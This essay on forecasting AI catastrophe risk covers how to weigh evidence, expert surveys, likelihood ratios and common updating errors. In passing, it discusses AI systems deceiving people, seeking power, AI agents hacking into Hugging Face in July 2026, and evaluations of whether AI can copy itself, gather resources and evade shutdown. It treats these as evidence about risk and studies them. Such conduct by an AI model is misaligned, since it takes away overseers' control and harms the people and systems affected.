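McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether interviews with experts could produce more informative questions than the popular ones on forecasting websites. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. They defined extinction as a population below 5,000.

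Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question. They and eleven experts then considered a shortlist more carefully, though each expert answered only some of the questions on it. The superforecasters' average starting estimate was about 0.25%, and the experts' was 16.8%.

The interviewers didn't ask about timelines directly, but the experts' answers generally suggested that those with shorter timelines also saw more risk. This is weak evidence for the correlation that the common-cause view is meant to explain, because the researchers found the experts through their own contacts and through recommendations.

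Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular questions. Restrictions on computing power scored only 0.13% of the maximum, which fits the model's prediction that news about resources matters little. However, a law restricting computing power would also be a sign of how seriously governments take AI.

However, a question about machines matching human intelligence scored only 0.14%. In the model, learning whether AI arrives by 2040 is worth 6%. If the superforecasters had seen early arrival as a sign that AI is hard to control, they should have found the question about human-level machines much more informative than the one about restrictions. They seem to have treated the arrival of powerful AI and the danger from it as nearly separate.

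The table gives the factor by which each event would multiply a group's average estimate.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems cut many people off from their money, voting, travel or the internet (by 2030) | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| AI gives a serious warning sign of deception (by 2030) | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Deep learning earns a great deal of revenue (by 2030) | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI because it seeks power (by 2050) | 2.4 | 1.4 |
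| Investment in AI is high but signs of safety are few (between 2050 and 2070) | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The experts could not have multiplied their estimates by 13.4, because 16.8% × 13.4 is more than 100%. Odds have no upper limit, but the first event would still multiply the superforecasters' odds by about 14 and the experts' by 2.3. Many experts already expected trouble of this kind, so seeing it would teach them less.

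The superforecasters responded mainly to visible harm, while the experts' estimates rose by the largest factor for a world that invests heavily in AI without making it safe. High investment alone is evidence about resources, but when combined with few signs of safety, it is also evidence about control.

These averages depend heavily on single people. The first event ranked highest in large part because of one strongly affected respondent, and every question had at least one respondent who learned little or nothing from it. One reader of a summary of the study by the Forecasting Research Institute was surprised that the experts were so sure a warning would raise the risk, since it might also spur governments to act.

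### Slow and rapid progress

The panel's survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, is larger and more recent than either study. In it, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table shows the median expert's answers.

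| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The ratio of 5 is larger than the model's ratio of 3.1 for early versus late arrival. The panel's question is ambiguous in the same way as the question about an investment collapse. The experts emphasized having less time to adapt, but we can't tell from this how much of the fivefold difference is a direct effect.

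The three dates help test one part of the direct effect, which is that slow progress may delay a catastrophe until after the deadline. If slow progress only postponed the same catastrophe, the estimates in the two columns should get closer as the deadline gets later. They do between 2030 and 2050 but not between 2050 and 2100, when the median estimate rises by about one point in the slow world and about five in the rapid world. The deadline therefore probably explains little of the difference by 2100, although subtracting medians is only a rough guide.

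Critics objected in 2025 that even the panel's slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, so people who expected less had no scenario that described their view. In the slow scenario, AI would handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots would make coffee and load dishwashers. A coauthor of the survey report, speaking personally and not for the institute, replied that people only had to choose the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower.

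The slow scenario assumed that AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems and that humans would still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. As of December 2026, this year's mathematical proofs have already made that false, at least for mental work. A forecaster using the panel's numbers today therefore shouldn't treat 2% as the estimate for a world that could still happen exactly as described.

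They also need a probability for each scenario, and the panel's early figures are misleading. The survey had asked what share of panel members would eventually choose each scenario, and the institute at first reported the answers as probabilities. Someone who is 51% sure that AI will transform the world by 2030, and otherwise expects little change, might predict that every panel member will choose "rapid" and so answer 100%, although their own probability is 51%. The institute has since corrected the wording.

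### Which of the 2030 questions have answers?

One of the questions from 2023 has clearly been settled. It asked whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining Hilbert problems or one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 was enough for a yes, as was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November.

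The worried group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. If we took the worried group's estimate as the probability under H and the sceptics' as the probability under L, the result would favour L by 2 to 1 and lower the probability of H from 50% to 33%. But the panel's 2025 forecasts on the Millennium problems suggested a ratio of about 3 to 1 in favour of H.

The two results differ because the 2025 ratio compared experts who disagreed about scaling, whereas Rosenberg and colleagues grouped people by how dangerous they thought AI was. The ratio of 3 may still be right for scaling, but the people who feared AI most were not the ones who predicted this result. That fits the earlier tournament, in which views on long-term risk were almost unrelated to accuracy.

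In 2023, the participants had also estimated the risk of catastrophe conditional on such a result. The worried group's median was 20% if AI solved one of the problems and 23.8% if it didn't, so a success would have made them slightly less worried. The sceptics' medians were 0.12% if it did and 0.10% if it didn't. In the two-worldview model, a surprise with a ratio of 3 raises the estimate by 5.3 points. The forecasters' answers are much closer to the version in which scaling and control are unrelated, where the same surprise adds only 0.4 points. Although these were ten-minute forecasts, they are a good reason to doubt that a mathematical breakthrough should raise the estimate by much.

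Other questions are close to an answer:

- **Bug-free code.** The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof passed several checking programs, so AI can already produce very long code without errors in at least one setting. The question asks whether it can do so reliably. Both groups thought a yes likely, so it should change little.
- **Disabling an AI that seeks power.** Hacking counts as power-seeking under the question's rules, so the break-in by OpenAI agents in July 2026 meets half of the conditions. The answer is yes if OpenAI tried to disable or destroy one of those systems because of it. The worried group's estimate was 30% after a yes and 17.8% after a no.
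- **Dangerous abilities.** The break-in does not settle this question, because evaluators have to conclude that AI can plan its own copying, acquire resources and evade shutdown in realistic conditions.

The answer to the last question would be the most informative about which group was right. The worried participants thought such a finding 25 times as likely as the sceptics did (25% against 1%), a much larger ratio than for any of the capability questions, though a median of 1% from eleven people is too rough to use without adjustment. Such a finding should change the estimate of a forecaster undecided between the two groups much more than another mathematical proof would.

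## Mistakes that make the update too large or too small

A forecaster can choose sensible likelihood ratios and still reach a bad estimate, for example by counting the same evidence twice or updating only on bad news.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the earlier example, a larger model gained skills that nobody had trained it for. That evidence raised the catastrophe estimate from 12.9% to 18.2% and the chance of early arrival from 44% to 57.5%. The forecaster may then notice that their timeline has shortened, remember that short timelines are associated with danger, and apply the ratio of 3 again for the same evidence. This raises the odds of H to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, and the catastrophe estimate to 21.4%.

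The second step is wrong because it counts the extra danger of an earlier date a second time. The timeline shortened only because H became more probable, and the 18.2% already includes that danger.

In a milder version of this mistake, the forecaster leaves H at 75% but adds the increase implied by the correlation with timing. Reweighting the 20.8% for early arrival and the 6.7% for late arrival by the new chance of early arrival gives 14.8%, which is 1.9 points above the starting estimate. Adding those 1.9 points to 18.2% gives 20.1%.

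A forecaster who gives two reasons for raising an estimate of catastrophe should check whether both come from the same observation, by asking how probable the second reason was once the first was known. For example, the two reasons might be a model's new skills and a shorter AI timeline. If the timeline got shorter only because of those skills, it adds no further evidence, and its likelihood ratio is 1. If a separate report on agents doing research also shortened the timeline, that report gets its own likelihood ratio.

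Scores from a single model release raise the same problem. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 leaderboard. Among the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79% of the variation.

Suppose a new model sets five records, each worth a ratio of 1.5 by itself. Multiplying the ratios gives 7.6 and a catastrophe estimate of 21.1%. But if every pair of scores has a correlation of r, a standard formula treats them as worth

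5 ÷ (1 + 4r)

independent scores. At r = 0.79 that is 1.2 scores, so the combined ratio is only about 1.6 (1.5^1.2) and the estimate is 15.4%.

This probably overcorrects. The scores are correlated partly because newer models are better at everything, which a forecaster already expects. The correlation that matters is between the *surprises*. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the leading factor's share of the common variation fell by about 15 percentage points. But even at r = 0.5, five scores count as only 1.7 independent ones, and the estimate is 16.3%.

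The correlation between benchmark scores may also be weakening. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so they are only suggestive. If models are specialising, a record in mathematics and a record in general knowledge should be treated as more independent evidence than two records in mathematics.

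Repeated stories are harder to notice than repeated scores. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) found in experiments that many people don't allow for this, so their beliefs change too much when a story is repeated. METR's report on Anthropic led to news articles, blog posts and revised forecasts, but someone who read ten of them had still seen only one investigation.

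People can also count the same expert opinion more than once. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests that people treat each other's timelines as independent when they may all come from the same ten or so people. The remedy is to ask forecasters how they arrived at their dates and to count those who borrowed from the same source as one.

### Updates a forecaster can see coming

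In 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, Joe Carlsmith described a familiar pattern. A new model appears, people who had not been worried try it, and they become much more worried. If they could have predicted this reaction, their earlier estimate was probably too low, because today's estimate should already equal the average of the estimates a person expects to hold later, weighted by their probabilities:

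P(catastrophe) = P(news) × P(catastrophe | news) + P(no news) × P(catastrophe | no news).

People sometimes conclude that they should never be able to predict the direction of their next update. That isn't true. Suppose the next generation of models has a 95% chance of being impressive under H and a 65% chance under L, so an undecided forecaster gives it 80%. If the models are impressive, the probability of H rises to 59% and the catastrophe estimate rises by 2 points, to 14.9%. If they disappoint, the probability of H falls to 12.5% and the estimate falls by 8 points, to 4.8%. The average is

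80% × 14.9% + 20% × 4.8% = 12.9%,

which is where the forecaster started. They should expect to become slightly more worried, but they have no reason to raise the estimate today, because the less likely fall is four times as large as the rise.

The same rule limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. Carlsmith notes that nobody should think there is more than a one-in-ten chance that their estimate will ever grow tenfold. Otherwise the average of their future estimates would be higher than their present one. The sceptics who put the risk at 0.12% can therefore think there is at most a 12% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%. A sceptic who thinks the chance is higher should raise their present estimate.

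Carlsmith thinks that many people break the rule that your current estimate should equal the average of the estimates you expect to hold later, because their gut reactions lag behind their explicit beliefs. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a future model will be "scary smart". In the abstract, they put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if the model is scary smart and 10% if it isn't, which averages 18%. But when they use the model, its abilities feel real for the first time and they raise the risk to 50%. If 50% is the right response to a scary smart model, their earlier estimate should have been 42% (80% × 50% + 20% × 10%).

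He made this mistake himself with the 5% estimate from his chain of premises. He had given a 65% chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by 2070, so the 5% implied that if he saw such AI, he would put the risk at under 8%. He realised he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate.

Gut reactions can also mislead. Someone who is afraid of flying will give a higher chance of a crash once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate in advance to match. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more. A reasonable test is whether the experience would provide information, as watching a model do a week of unfamiliar work would, but hearing it speak in a charming voice would not. To check their current estimate, a forecaster can imagine each outcome in detail, write down the estimate they would then defend, and average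 these estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If the average differs from their current estimate, they should correct the current estimate, even if they have often defended it in public.

*Polarization is not standard Bayesian* points out that people's beliefs often change predictably when they sort themselves into ideological groups. For example, someone who takes a job among researchers worried about AI can probably guess which way their catastrophe estimate will go. They should give little weight to their new colleagues' agreement, which they expected, and more to any argument they had not heard before.

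Forecasters who record their estimates can check them for excessive swings. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) proves that if a person updates correctly, the squares of their changes will on average add up to the fall in p × (1 − p), where p is their estimate. That quantity is 0.112 for someone at 12.9%, and zero once the answer is known. Each move from 10% to 20% or back adds 0.01 to the sum of squares, so eleven such moves add about as much as the average path from 12.9% to the final answer. One person can exceed the average by chance, but if they have moved that much and are still near 12.9%, they have probably been reacting to noise.

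Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' estimates moved 20% too much. Forecasters whose estimates moved a lot on one question tended to have estimates that moved a lot on others too.

### Answering from a mood

Heninger got the idea of a "general factor of doom", a mood that influences all of a person's answers, from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage and doubted current efforts were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), although they seem to have the most reason to want another option. One commenter proposed a less psychological explanation, that experts who want emissions cuts may see geoengineering as competing with those cuts.

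In the two-worldview model, a forecaster's mood can change numbers that the news doesn't affect. Suppose an incident was twice as probable under H as under L, which raises the catastrophe estimate to 16.4%. A forecaster who also feels that everything is getting worse might raise H's risks from 25% and 20% to 30% and 25%. The estimate would then be 19.8%, but no evidence would support the increase from 16.4%. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by writing a separate reason beside each number they change and restoring any number that has none.

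Heninger proposes testing whether one mood drives people's answers to nine questions about AI by checking whether those answers are correlated. The questions include how soon AGI will arrive, how fragile good values are, whether simple alignment failures will come before catastrophic ones, and how hard it would be to enforce rules on AI research.

He also suggests an exercise people can do alone, in which they pick a gloomy or hopeful answer to each of the nine questions at random, then try to describe a plausible future that fits all nine answers. There are 512 possible combinations. Someone who can imagine only the all-gloomy and all-hopeful futures should suspect that their answers come from their mood.

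But some of these answers ought to go together. In the comments on Heninger's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo replied that timelines, takeoff speeds and catastrophe estimates "really should be heavily correlated", since a short timeline and a fast takeoff both leave less time to prepare and to fix mistakes. Richard Korzekwa agreed in part. If AGI is something that current research will fall into by default and with little warning, he wrote, it makes sense to be pessimistic about timelines, takeoff, alignment and coordination all at once. He then listed four beliefs that often accompany this view but don't follow from it:

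- that warning signs will not improve anyone's behaviour at all
- that somebody will pour resources into AGI even against a serious effort to stop them
- that narrow AI hardly matters
- that computing costs will keep falling on trend

Kokotajlo accepted that these four should correlate only mildly with views on timelines and takeoff, and that somebody should measure the correlation. They are a better test than the original nine because both sides agreed beforehand on what a strong correlation would mean.

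Field's survey offers a little evidence that a single attitude doesn't determine all of an expert's answers. The experts' views on whether some AIs may deserve moral concern hardly correlated with their other beliefs. But that question is neither gloomy nor hopeful, so optimism or pessimism might not affect how experts answer it.

### Dramatic events and false alarms

Scott Alexander argues in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) that people should rarely change their beliefs much because of one shocking event. One of his examples is whether COVID escaped from a laboratory. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely, one giving a 33% chance per decade of a pandemic from a lab leak and the other 10%. Their overall estimate is about 21%. If they learn that COVID was a leak, the probability of the first theory rises to 76% and their estimate to 27.5%. If they learn it wasn't,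 their estimate falls to 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably also want to ban it at 20%, so the answer matters less than one would think from the public argument about it.

He advises people to estimate beforehand how often events of each size will happen. When one happens, they can check whether it fits their estimate and, apart from that, carry on as planned.

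The arithmetic depends on both theories having given a leak a substantial probability. If the second theory had given 1% per decade instead of 10%, a leak would raise the first theory to 97% and the overall estimate from 17% to 32%. *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* accepts that people should change their minds a lot after an event they had thought nearly impossible, or one that reveals a flaw in their picture of the world. People who had never considered a danger have no expected frequency to compare with the event, so they may reasonably change their minds more than an expert does.

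OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was dramatic, but a forecaster who had thought such an event twice as probable under H would be justified in moving only to an estimate of 16.4%. Moving to 40% after reading the headlines would be too large an update, because even certainty about H gives only 23.6%. To justify 40%, the forecaster would need a separate reason to think that H itself is more dangerous.

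AI systems handle so many tasks that a few will go very badly even if failures are extremely rare. The failure rate is therefore usually better evidence than the most alarming example.

People can also make the opposite mistake and wrongly dismiss a warning after harmless events, as the patient in Astral Codex Ten's story did after surviving small doses of a drug. When nothing happens, people should lose little trust in a warning that gave only a 2% chance of disaster, as in the earlier example, but a lot of trust in a confident one. The same essay describes an imaginary pundit who says at every election that there is a 90% chance the winners will end democracy. A listener who thinks the chance is almost zero, but trusts the pundit as much as themselves, starts with an estimate of 45%. After three elections without a dictatorship, their estimate should fall to 0.09%.

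How much a failed warning counts against later ones also depends on whether the danger grows. A drug becomes toxic at some dose, and AI will become powerful at some level of ability, so a warning that came too early may still be right about the next dose or model. Repeated warnings that an election will lead to dictatorship are different, because nothing makes dictatorship more likely at each election. Before dismissing people who have warned about every new model, a forecaster should find out what probability they gave each time and whether they expected it to rise.

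Most AI news consists of small items, and people tend to overreact to those. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, showed 500 people evidence of 16 different strengths. The subjects treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was, and strong evidence as weaker than it was. Prices in sports betting and stock options showed the same pattern, so higher stakes don't seem to correct the error. The table uses the paper's formula, which was fitted to the experiment and measures strength as the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

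| True likelihood ratio | Ratio that people act on |
|---|---|
| 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 1.2 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 2.6 |
| 25 | 8.5 |

Subjects overreacted to evidence with a likelihood ratio below about 1.8 and underreacted to stronger evidence. Ten independent items with a ratio of 1.05 should together raise the catastrophe estimate from 12.9% to 15.4%, but someone who reacted as the subjects did would raise it to 17.3%. The same person would react too little to the finding that the worried group thought 25 times as likely as the sceptics did. A forecaster can correct for this by setting aside items with ratios near 1 until there are enough to assess together, and by calculating large updates on paper.

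### Counting only bad news, and changing the worldview afterwards

Breakthroughs make headlines, and years without one don't. With the earlier chances of a surprise in any year (30% under H and 10% under L), suppose that a decade brings one surprise and nine quiet years. Someone who updates only on the surprise ends the decade at 18.2%. But each quiet year has a ratio of 70 to 90, and nine of them, if independent, outweigh the surprise:

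3 × (70 ÷ 90)^9 = 0.31.

The probability of H should fall to 24% and the catastrophe estimate to 7.3%. Carlsmith recalls a worried person who said offhand that he would accept observations as grounds for concern, but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. If every observation on record has moved the estimate up, that is a sign of this mistake. One remedy is to choose a date, such as the end of each year, and apply the likelihood ratio for whatever did not happen by then.

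People can also avoid an update by changing what their worldview means. Suppose a forecaster put half their belief in worldview L, and that AI's chance of solving a Millennium problem was 10% under L and 30% under worldview H. After the Navier–Stokes solution, a supporter of L might say that L ruled out only *general* ability, not brilliant mathematics. That may be a sensible view, but it was only one version of L. If the chance of the solution was 50% under this version and zero under the rest of L, this version made up a fifth of L, or 10% of the forecaster's total belief.

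| Worldview | Probability before | Chance of the solution | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 50% | 30% | 75% |
| L, allowing for brilliant mathematics | 10% | 50% | 25% |
| L, ruling it out | 40% | 0% | 0% |

The surviving version of L has gained credibility, but H still rises to 75%, as it would have without the distinction. If the supporter instead gives the surviving version L's whole 50%, H falls to 37.5% and the catastrophe estimate drops to 10.2%, so a result that was unlikely under L ends up supporting L. Supporters of H can make the same mistake after models behave well, by saying that H was only ever about much stronger models. People can refine a worldview after seeing a result, as long as the new version starts with only the share of belief it had before the result.

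### A checklist

Before the news:

1. Write down what each worldview means and how probable it makes each possible result, including an uneventful one.
2. Write down the estimate you would hold after each result, and check that the average equals today's estimate.

After the news:

3. Find out what caused it, and whether you have already counted that cause.
4. Treat results from one release, report or group of friends as nearly one piece of evidence.
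5. Give a separate reason for every number you change.
6. Compare a shocking event with how often you expected such events.
7. Apply the ratio for what failed to happen as well.
8. If you have redefined a worldview, start the new version at the probability it had before the news.
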